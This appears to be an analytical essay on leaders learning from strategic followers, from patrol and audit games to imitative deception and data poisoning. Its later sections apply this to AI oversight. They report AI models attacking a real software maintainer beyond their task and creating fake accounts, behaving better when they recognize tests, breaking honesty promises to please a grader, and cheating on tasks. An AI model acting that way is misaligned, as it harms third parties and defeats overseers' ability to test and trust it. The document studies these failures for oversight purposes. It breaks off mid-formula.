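The estimates describe poachers who keep behaving as they did under the even split. Choosing a plan by these estimates leads to the worst one in the table, and more years of coin tosses would make the estimates more precise without correcting this. The model with w = 0 gives the same result, so the method, though model-free for refugees, here includes a model of a follower who never reacts.

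Secretly changing the patrols for a few weeks would have the same flaw. If poachers don't notice the change, the leader learns how the new patrols perform against poachers who are still responding to the old ones.

*Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two equally large groups of customers. Customers in the first group pay immediately and always buy, for a profit of $10, or $5 if they have a coupon. Those in the second group leave the product in their online cart. They never buy without a coupon, and they buy three times in four with one.

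The shop first gives coupons to a random half of all customers, whatever they do. This experiment correctly shows that a coupon raises profit by $3.75 per customer who leaves the product in the cart and lowers it by $5 per customer who pays immediately. The natural rule is to give coupons only to customers who leave the product in the cart. Based on the experimental data, this rule should earn $6.875 per customer.

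Once the rule is in force, half of those who would have bought anyway leave the product in the cart to get the coupon. Profit is $5.625, and the benefit of giving a coupon to a customer with a full cart falls from $3.75 to $0.83. The best rule gives coupons to only 75% of these customers, which makes waiting less attractive, and earns $5.703. The shop's disappointment is $1.25 and its regret only about $0.08, even though its experiment had no estimation error.

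*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) shows what is needed to correct for such reactions using old data. Vo, Reddy and colleagues consider a bank that tells rejected applicants which changes would improve their chances, then lets them reapply. The bank sees each applicant before and after the change, so it can estimate how burdensome changes are to different people and predict who would respond to another policy. The correction assumes that applicants choose only among the suggested changes and that their sensitivity to this burden follows a particular distribution, so a leader who uses it is again relying on a behavior model.

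A model may also rank most policies correctly but be wrong about the next change. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that repeatedly replace their own policies, and argues for testing whether a replacement is still an improvement given the responses it causes.

### Trials that vary the commitment

To test a commitment without a model of the follower, the leader has to put it into effect, let followers learn about it, and compare the results with those of another commitment. The leader should assign the commitments at random, and can do so across separate followers, places or periods.

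**Separate followers.** *Monitoring Corruption* reports an experiment in over 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The researchers told a random group of villages that the government would certainly audit their project, when the usual probability was about 4%. The announcement cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Engineers independently estimated the true cost of every road, so closer auditing could not by itself raise measured corruption. A park service would need a similarly independent measure, because rangers find more snares where they patrol more.

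In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues describe a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Local police chiefs named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, always put their checkpoint on the best road. Others rotated it among all three, and a third group had no campaign. Nobody announced the schedules, but drivers could learn about them on the road.

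Rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers counted accidents in each station's whole area, including roads without checkpoints. If they had counted only accidents on the best road, a plan that just moved drunk drivers to other roads could have looked like a success.

**Periods.** Munro proposes announcing a different rule to each batch of customers and using the average profits to decide which rule to try next. A Gaussian process predicts the profit of untried rules, assuming only that profit changes smoothly with the rule, so the method needs no theory of how customers react. But customers need time to notice each change, and the effects of one period can carry over into the next. In Rajasthan, for example, accidents in areas with rotating checkpoints stayed lower for 90 days after the campaign ended.

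In all three designs, the sample size depends mainly on how many times the leader assigned a commitment, not on how many attacks followed. A thousand attacks in one park during one season may all reflect the same drought. Suppose the average loss per attack varies between comparable park-seasons with a standard deviation of 1. With ten park-seasons for each of two commitments, the standard error of the difference is √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45. That is usually small enough to detect the difference of 1.06 between the ranger's even split and spending 60% of the time at the waterhole. For a difference of 0.1 to reach two standard errors, each commitment would need about 800 park-seasons.

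A realistic trial can therefore detect a bad commitment but cannot fine-tune a good one. It also measures only the commitments it includes. The Indonesian experiment compared audit probabilities of 4% and 100%, so predicting the effect of a 30% probability would again require a model.

### Costs, small steps and repeated tests

Trying a bad commitment can do lasting harm, so the leader can first use the behavior model and a worst-case rule to exclude the most dangerous candidates, then test the rest against the current plan. In a staged deployment, the leader introduces the new commitment in a few randomly chosen places and extends it to others only if the results are good.

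Small steps limit the damage further but can't guarantee safety near a cliff. Suppose the defender in the two-target game starts by covering A 70% of the time and reduces this by two percentage points per period. The loss falls steadily from 1.40 to 1.20 at 60%, then jumps to 4.20 at 58%. A defender who checks after every step has one bad period and learns that the jump lies between 60% and 58%. A defender who goes straight to 50% because the first steps worked loses 5.00.

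A small first stage can also be misleading if followers can move. When three of thirty parks adopt a new plan, their poachers may go to the other parks. The plan then looks good in the trial but may achieve much less once every park adopts it. The leader can check for this by recording losses in neighboring parks and testing the plan across whole regions.

Choosing the winner of a trial brings back the optimizer's curse, but a second trial of the winner alone gives an unbiased estimate if followers have not changed in the meantime.

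But followers often do change their behavior. In Rajasthan, the number of drunk drivers caught per night stayed steady at rotating checkpoints but fell over time at fixed ones. Results from the first week would have made the fixed checkpoints look better at catching drunk drivers than they were in the long run.

The best commitment can depend on what followers have already learned. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to compare other campaigns. Given drivers' actual beliefs at the start, the best campaign under the model lasted 100 days. Had drivers started with correct beliefs about the police's strategy, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the best road. These are promised values that would need their own trial, but they suggest that one campaign can change which campaign should come next. A leader should therefore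 keep some places on an alternative commitment after the first trial, and repeat the comparison once followers have had time to adapt.

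## Followers who shape the data about themselves

The errors described in earlier sections were accidental and came from small samples, narrow data or a wrong model. A follower that knows the leader is learning can also cause errors deliberately, by behaving during data collection in a way that leads the leader to choose a commitment the follower prefers. The simplest form of this deception is imitation, in which the follower consistently acts as if it had different preferences.

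### Imitating another attacker

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two targets, A and B, and one guard. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if it meets the guard. The defender does not know the attacker's payoffs, so it tries different levels of coverage and infers them from the attacker's choices.

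If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time. If the attacker acts as though A were worth only 1, the defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker is indifferent between the targets in the first case and only seems to be in the second, and attacks A in both.

| Attacker's behavior | Coverage of A | Attacker's true payoff | Defender's loss |
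|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Acts as if A were worth 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The defender expects to lose 0.50 and does lose 0.50, so its disappointment is zero, but its regret, judged by the attacker's real preferences, is 0.25. A randomized trial would not reveal the problem either, because the attacker would respond to every alternative as the attacker it is imitating would.

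### Why the defender ends up playing maximin

Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that, if the attacker can imitate any preferences, one of its best lies always leads the defender to play the defender's own maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some coverage but never full coverage, every best lie has this effect, and one of them is to act as though the game were zero-sum. The defender can find its maximin strategy without a behavior model, so it has learned nothing useful, but the strategy still guarantees it the maximin payoff if the attacker later stops pretending.

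In the earlier guard game, the attacker values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and the defender's losses are 10 for A and 2 for B. An honest attacker gains 0.24 by attacking B, and the defender loses 1.20. If the attacker pretends to value A at 5/6 and B at 1/6, the defender sets p = 5/6, the attacker gains 0.33, and the defender loses 1.67.

Exaggerating further would backfire. If the attacker pretended to value A at 0.9, the defender would guard A about 90% of the time. The defender would then expect to lose 1.0 from an attack on A and 1.8 from an attack on B, so it would lower A's coverage slightly to attract the attack there. To keep up the pretense, the attacker would have to attack A, for a gain of only 0.06.

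Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, proved the same result and explained the intuition. The defender's payoff at the attacked target must be at least as high as at any other target the defender guards, or the defender would move some protection to the attacked one. Within that limit, the attacker wants as little coverage at the attacked target as possible, which also gives the defender the lowest payoff. They also showed that an attacker has no reason to lie when the game really is zero-sum.

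The result does not extend to all Stackelberg games. In one of Nguyen and Xu's examples, the two players want to spend the evening together, but the leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to opera and gets a payoff of 2, while the follower gets 1. But the follower can gain the advantage of committing first by acting as though it would choose basketball whatever the leader did. The leader's best commitment is then basketball, and the payoffs are reversed.

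### Committing to a policy in advance

These lies work because the defender always plays the best commitment against the attacker it seems to face. Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit to a policy, which specifies its coverage for each attacker type (a full set of attacker payoffs) it might learn. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate.

Suppose that A can only be worth 3 or 1 in the two-target example. The defender could adopt this policy:

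- If A seems to be worth 3, cover A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, as before.
- If A seems to be worth 1, cover A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49.

In the second case, an attacker who really valued the targets equally would strictly prefer B. An attacker who values A at 3 must therefore attack B to imitate him, and gets 0.51 instead of 1.50. He would get 0.75 by acting honestly, so he stops imitating, and the defender's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Against an attacker who does value A at 1, the defender loses an extra 0.01.

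The adjustment has to depend on the type. Gan, Guo and colleagues also mention a simpler rule that always covers B slightly less than the learned optimum does. That would remove the incentive for this lie, but an honest attacker who valued A at 3 would then prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.76, which is worse than being deceived.

To score a policy, they divide the defender's payoff against each type of attacker by what the defender would have earned had that attacker been honest, and take the lowest ratio. All payoffs must first be made non-negative, here by adding 1. The naive defender scores 0.50/0.75, or 67%, and the policy above scores 0.49/0.50, or 98%. The worst-case payoff would be a poor measure because no policy can earn more than the maximin payoff against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to the defender's.

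When the list of follower types is finite, an algorithm can find the best policy quickly in security games, but the same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) likewise found that policies can reduce the leader's loss in general games, but the best policy is intractable to compute.

When the defender has no list of types, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest randomly choosing one of the targets that the learned type finds equally good and making it slightly more attractive. Unlike an honest attacker, an imitator is not indifferent between these targets. In the two-target example, this would cut the imitator's payoff from 1.50 to 1.00, which is still more than it would get by being honest.

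The measured benefit depended on which attacker types were possible. In simulated games with up to 100 types, ignoring deception hurt the defender very little when the types were random. When the researchers added a zero-sum type, a defender who ignored deception did much worse, and the best policy sometimes recovered almost all of the loss. The randomized rule usually performed between these two. A defender therefore gains most from a policy when an attacker can pass as purely hostile, which is plausible.

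### Planting part of the data

A park has many poachers, so any one of them accounts for only some of the recorded attacks. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) studies a defender who knows the attackers' payoffs and fits a single quantal response parameter, λ, to all the recorded attacks. Most attackers behave honestly but make mistakes. One is perfectly rational and chooses its attacks during data collection to influence the fitted λ.

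Maximum likelihood sets λ so that the model's average attacker payoff matches the average in the records, so the deceiver can lower the estimate by attacking poor targets. Suppose one of two targets is worth 1 point more than the other, and honest attackers with a λ of 2 make 100 attacks. About 88 of those attacks will be on the better target. The table shows what happens when the deceiver adds 25 attacks.

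| The 25 added attacks | Share of all attacks on the better target | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|
| All on the better target (honest) | 90% | 2.2 |
| All on the worse target (deceptive) | 70% | 0.9 |

A low λ suggests that attackers choose almost at random, so the defender gives too little attention to the targets attackers want most. After the defender commits, the deceiver attacks the best target available.

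Nguyen, Sinha and He simulated games with 40 targets, in which the defender had used five coverage plans and seen 50 honest attacks under each. The deceiver could push the learned λ to a very small value, which substantially raised its own payoff and lowered the defender's. The effect was larger when the deceiver made a greater share of the attacks and when the honest attackers behaved more randomly. Unlike the imitator, this attacker stops deceiving, so the defender may notice afterward that its losses are higher than the model predicted.

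### Working back to the honest attackers

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) show in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* that a defender who knows the deceiver's share of the attacks can infer a range for the true λ. Suppose the defender in the last example learns a λ of 0.87 and knows that the deceiver made 25 of the 125 attacks. If all 25 were on the worse target, 88 of the 100 honest attacks were on the better one, and the true λ is 2.0. If all 25 were on the better target, 63 of the honest attacks were also on it, and the true λ is about 0.53.

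Knowing the deceiver's goal can narrow this range. If it wanted the lowest possible λ, the true value must be 2.0. If it wanted exactly 0.87, the true value could be anywhere between 0.53 and 2.0. Butler and colleagues prove that the true values consistent with the deceiver's best lie always form an interval, and that the learned λ never falls as the true one rises. A binary search can therefore find both ends of the interval. When there are few attacks, they repeat the search for several simulated random draws and keep the smallest interval that covers all the results.

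The defender then chooses the coverage that maximizes the sum of its payoff against the rational attacker, weighted by that attacker's share, and its lowest payoff against the honest attackers over all λ in the interval. This is a worst-case commitment rule in which the deception model determines the set of possible followers.

In simulations averaged over more than 200 games per setting, this defender earned significantly more than a naive one that ignored deception, and the deceiver earned less. But part of the gain may come from planning for a rational attacker rather than from correcting λ, since the naive defender treats all attackers as equally error-prone. The method also assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. A deceiver who anticipated the correction could choose its attacks to mislead the new defender instead.

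### Why more data and better training don't help

Collecting more data reduces random noise but not bias that followers introduce deliberately. If a fifth of the attacks are deceptive, the learned λ in the example stays near 0.87 with 125 attacks or 125,000, though the larger sample makes this wrong value look more precise.

Averaging over possible followers doesn't solve the problem if the leader calculates their probabilities from planted data. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) shows how an attacker can tamper with data so that the attacker's preferred action has the highest expected payoff under the victim's posterior. The attacker only needs to control the differences in expected payoff between that action and the others, not the whole posterior.

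Decision-focused training has the same weakness, because it estimates the payoff of each plan from the recorded attacks. In problems without a reacting follower, Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, found that planted data designed to harm a two-stage learner could also harm a decision-focused one. Attacks designed directly against decision-focused learners took a lot of computation and were unreliable, but this difficulty offers only modest protection if an attacker can design its data against the simpler two-stage learner instead.

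### What deception costs the follower

Gan, Guo and colleagues leave out what both sides gain or lose during learning because they assume that the final commitment lasts much longer. In their two-target example, if the defender tests a coverage of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, an honest attacker would attack A and expect 1.2, but the imitator has to attack B and expects 0.6. Once the defender has settled on the even split, the attacker gains 0.75 per round from the lie, so it would take eight of these rounds to make up for the loss from ten such test rounds. An attacker who expects to leave before then does better by being honest.

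An attacker loses nothing by imitating another type when both types would attack the same target, but that response doesn't help the defender tell them apart. The attacker gives up some payoff when it imitates the other type in a response that does distinguish them.

A poacher who is one of many also bears the whole loss from deception, while the others share the benefit of weaker patrols. A deceiver has to know when the leader is gathering data, as an AI system that recognizes tests would, and also how the leader fits its model and what the leader values. The attacker in Nguyen, Sinha and He's model even knows how the honest attackers behaved. These studies rely on theory and simulation, so they show what a capable deceiver could achieve, not how often real attackers try to deceive.

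### When learning from a patient follower pays

Albert and colleagues ask whether a leader can benefit from learning when the follower is fully strategic and as patient as the leader. In their first example, the leader can't. A seller offers an item to the same buyer in every round, and the buyer values it at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 per round.

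A seller who asks for 96 first and drops to 35 if the buyer refuses would earn about 23 on average over two rounds, instead of 64. This is because a buyer with a value of 96 gains nothing by paying 96, but gains 61 by refusing once and then paying 35. No pricing policy that adapts to such a buyer can beat the best fixed price, a result known as the No Learning Theorem.

Albert and colleagues prove that learning does help in other games if there are enough rounds and two conditions hold at the leader's best fixed commitment:

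- Some group of follower types responds differently from all the other types.
- The leader would choose a different commitment if it knew that the follower belonged to that group.

The policy in the proof keeps the usual commitment until the last round, then switches only if the follower has always responded like a member of the group. An outsider who imitates the group loses something in every round and gains in only one, so with enough rounds the imitation isn't worthwhile. The first condition fails in the pricing game because some type of buyer is always indifferent between buying and refusing.

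In games with random follower payoffs, the probability that the conditions fail falls at least as fast as 1 over the number of types. With five actions for each side, the conditions held in 40 of 100 simulated games with two types and 71 of 100 with five types. When the follower had 15 actions, these counts rose to 73 and 98. Learning can also help when the conditions fail, so the counts are lower bounds on how often learning helps. They don't measure the size of the benefit, which in the proof comes only from the final round.

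One example is a security game with two targets and one guard. The attacker values its favorite target at 1 and the other at 0.5, and the defender doesn't know which is the favorite. A fixed policy of guarding each target with equal probability stops half of the attacks. The best adaptive policy stops an average of 56% over two rounds and 59% over five. A defender who knew the favorite could stop 67% with a fixed commitment, so learning over five rounds gains about half as much as knowing the favorite from the start.

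This is consistent with the maximin result. The naive defender in Gan, Guo and colleagues' model acts on whatever it learns for the rest of the game, so a follower who lies successfully benefits in every later round. But the leader in Albert and colleagues' model commits in advance to how it will use each possible history of responses, so it can limit what a follower gains by lying.

The benefit therefore depends on followers believing that the leader will keep to its policy. Otherwise, the leader faces what economists call the ratchet effect, in which a firm produces less than it could because high output now would lead the regulator to set a higher target later. The benefit is also an average over types whose probabilities the leader knows. Albert and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result that a fixed policy is already the best choice for leaders who maximize their worst-case payoff.

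## Rules tuned against predicted AI behavior

An overseer who sets rules for an AI system is in much the same position as a park service planning patrols, with the overseer as the leader and the AI system as the follower. The commitment may be an audit rate, a list of permitted tools, a sentence in the system's instructions or a reward used in training. The overseer does not know how the system would respond to each rule and so picks the one with the best predicted results.

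A follower can only respond to a commitment it knows about. Poachers learn about patrols by watching for months, but many AI systems start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Such a system can respond to an audit rate only if its instructions state the rate or if training under that rate has shaped its behavior. An overseer can test a new instruction in an afternoon, but testing a new training reward means training the system again, which produces a different follower.

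Four kinds of evidence can serve as the behavior model:

| Predictor | What the overseer observes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the same system | Its behavior in trial episodes | Chance, and differences between trials and real use |
| An earlier version | Its behavior in tests or past use | Whatever the update changed |
| A simulated agent | The behavior of a stand-in | Whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce |
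| The system's own account | Its answers to questions | Gaps between its answers and its actions |

The security game experiments used human players and simulated attackers, so applying their lessons to AI systems is an inference. The arithmetic behind the optimizer's curse is the same for any follower, but the size of the prediction errors, and whether they average out, depends on the AI system.

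### An audit rate chosen from unbiased tests

Suppose an AI system that writes code sometimes reports success when the code does not work. The overseer chooses to audit 5%, 10% or 20% of reports and states that share in the instructions. More audits take more work but make false reports rarer. The true failure rate, the share of tasks that end in a false report, is 4%, 3% or 2% respectively. The overseer tolerates a rate of up to 2%.

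The overseer does not know the true failure rates, so it runs 200 independent test episodes at each audit rate. It checks every test report, whatever the stated audit rate, then chooses the lowest audit rate with at most 4 failures. The measured failure rates are unbiased, and the failure counts average 8, 6 and 4 at the three audit rates. The table follows from the binomial distribution.

| Audit rate | True failure rate | Chance of at most 4 failures | Chance that the overseer chooses it | Average measured rate when chosen |
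|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 3% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 1.4% |
| None passes | | | 24.2% | |

The overseer has a 35% chance (9.5% plus 25.4%) of choosing an audit rate that leaves too many failures. Among cases in which at least one rate passes, the chance is 46%. At the chosen rate, the test shows 1.5% failures on average, but the true failure rate averages 2.6%. The average disappointment is therefore about 1.1 percentage points, even though each test was unbiased.

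Trying more rules makes a bad choice more likely. If the overseer instead tests ten wordings of an instruction, each with a true failure rate of 3%, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes. An automated search could try thousands of wordings and would almost certainly find some that pass by luck.

A fresh test of the chosen rule exposes the problem because the new episodes were not used to choose it. If the overseer chose the 5% audit rate after seeing three or four failures, another 200 episodes would produce eight failures on average. If the overseer deploys a rate only when it passes both tests, and otherwise deploys nothing, the chance of deploying a bad rate falls from 35% to 8%. But the chance of deploying the good rate also falls, from 41% to 26%, because its true failure rate is exactly at the limit.

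A larger fresh test does better on both counts. With 2,000 new episodes and a limit of 50 failures (2.5%), the 20% audit rate would pass about 95% of the time, the 10% rate about 10% of the time, and the 5% rate almost never. The overseer would deploy a bad rate in about 3% of cases and the good one in 39%. The slightly looser limit allows a failure rate just above the tolerance so that the test rejects fewer good rules.

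These figures hold only if the episodes are independent. Two hundred episodes made up of 20 runs on each of 10 tasks contain less information, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between two runs on the same task is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the 200 episodes contain about as much information as 42 independent ones.

### When answers and actions differ

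Asking an AI system about a rule is easier than testing the rule, but an incident in July 2026 shows how misleading the answers can be. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 test runs.

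Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, an AI agent periodically replaces its history with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

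After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This part of the experiment comes closest to testing a rule, and the instruction clearly had a large effect. But with only 25 samples, the true attack rate with the instruction could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that such limits would usually appear in the system's main instructions, where they might work better or worse.

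Six of the seven models in the replay, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models clearly behaved in ways that didn't match their answers.

The experiment tests an assumption that an overseer could easily make, that a system will not do what it describes as harmful and forbidden. The assumption was wrong for most of these models. The experiment does not measure how accurately models forecast their own behavior, because none of these questions asked them to do so.

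The answers could also be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred from a configuration file for an AI coding tool that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Asking the same question many times would not average out such errors.

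### Two tests with different predictions

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at why models stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
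|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Three models with rates of 1% or less in this table (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5) had frequently continued the attack in the replay. Used alone, the two tests would have led overseers to opposite views of these models. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. In the replay, the model had already planned the attack and was about to submit the code, whereas in the exercises it had to think of the attack and then get past the obstacles. A test that starts without prior work may therefore be a poor predictor of how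 a system behaves after hours on a hard task. Mythos 5 also became more likely to describe the maintainer as simulated the longer it worked.

The last column affects how an overseer should read a low failure rate. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles such as the difficulty of creating an account. If the overseer removed an obstacle by relaxing a permission, GPT-5.5's failure rate might rise more than Opus 5.5's. The stated reasons are only indicative, since many runs mixed both kinds of reason and some were hard to interpret.

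Blocking attacks on one target can also shift them to another, just as extra patrols at the waterhole send poachers to the ridge. In some replays, a model dropped its plan to attack one party after reasoning about the harm, but later attacked the maintainer.

Earlier versions predicted later ones poorly in this evaluation. A developer who judged OpenAI's models by GPT-5.5 would have expected no attempted deliveries, but the rate was 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later models.

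An update can change a rule's effect as well as the failure rate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added one line to its instructions, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
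|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

An overseer who had tested this line on Fable 5.1 would have discarded it as nearly useless. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. But a difference this large between neighboring versions is reason enough not to assume a test result still holds after an update.

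A simulated agent is another source of error because it at best copies the system's past behavior. Running more simulated episodes does not remove that error, just as more records from the even split did not help the ranger.

### When the system recognizes the test

The large effect of that one line in Fable 5.2 raises another problem. If a system behaves better when it believes someone is testing it, tests will understate its failures in real use.

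In the audit example, suppose the system recognizes half of the test episodes and never makes a false report in those. The measured failure rates at the three audit rates would then average 2%, 1.5% and 1%, instead of 4%, 3% and 2%, and the chance of choosing a bad audit rate would rise from 35% to 93%. A fresh test of 200 episodes would reduce the chance of deploying a bad rate only to 64%, because the system would recognize half of the new episodes too. Running 2,000 episodes at each audit rate instead of 200 would raise the chance of a bad choice to nearly 99%, because the measured failure rate would be less likely to come out high by chance and make the overseer reject the rule.

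Real systems show signs of recognizing tests. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility unprompted much more often, and they also attacked least. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

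Recognizing a test can also make a system look worse than it is, because a model that treats the whole environment as fake may take actions it would avoid if real people seemed to be affected. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% in the table above may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet. This does not fully excuse the attacks, which were outside its task even in a simulation. And in the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

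OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, relies partly on a comparison between models. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons are usually safer than absolute rates because an error that affects both models equally cancels out, as the shared oil estimate does in Smith and Winkler's example. But the error does not cancel out if one model recognizes simulations more often than the other, as Astra did in UK AISI's exercises. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

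GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most alignment tests, according to the system card's highlights as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores then mean alignment has worsened, because the tests have become more misleading. This conclusion follows only if recognizing those tests changes how the model behaves in them. The added line had an effect on Fable 5.2 but only a tiny one on Fable 5.1, which shows that recognition can change behavior but doesn't always do so.

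Misbehavior in a test should therefore count for more than a clean result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean result, with no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models acting as coding assistants. Zero failures in n independent episodes normally puts the true failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but only for situations that the system would treat in the same way as the test.

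### Systems that follow the grader

A system's ability to recognize a test matters more if it has learned to aim for high scores. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The system may learn to do what the developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

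*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a company where the grader rewards finishing the task but the leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave the models coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

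| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 episodes, so chance does not plausibly explain the larger gap. The late version also followed the grader more on coding style questions where neither answer is better, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages are weak evidence about released products. But they show that training for capability alone can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader wants.

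A system that responds strongly to rewards is easier for an overseer to steer, since a credible change in what earns a high score can cut broken promises from 87% to 9%. But the overseer's prediction then depends on the system having the same belief about what earns a high score in testing and in use. If it believes the test's grader rewards honesty, and later concludes that its users' ratings reward finished tasks, the test could underestimate broken promises by most of that 78-point difference. The late version resembles the exact best responder of the security games, while the early version is closer to a noisy follower.

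Further training may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalizing bad behavior may only teach such a system what earns a high score in that setting, without changing its tendency to follow the grader.

They put the beliefs into documents instead of the instructions because a capable model may treat a stated grader preference as a test and act on what it thinks the evaluators want. A stated audit rate has the same weakness. Part of its measured effect may come from telling the system that someone is watching this episode, rather than from whether the rate is 5% or 20%. An overseer can check this by comparing several stated rates with an otherwise identical instruction that mentions audits but gives no rate.

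The prompts used alongside a rule may also affect behavior. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It believes that such rates can depend on the software's prompts as well as the model's own tendencies. An overseer who tests a rule with one set of prompts and deploys it with another has therefore tested a different commitment from the one deployed.

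### Optimizing against a predicted judgment

AI researchers have measured the optimizer's curse directly in a related problem. To train a language model on human preferences, developers often first fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Past some point, the answers get worse as their predicted ratings rise. Researchers call this reward-model overoptimization.

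Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its ratings to train smaller reward models, optimized answers against these, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. The improvement in the gold score was close to

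d(α − βd)

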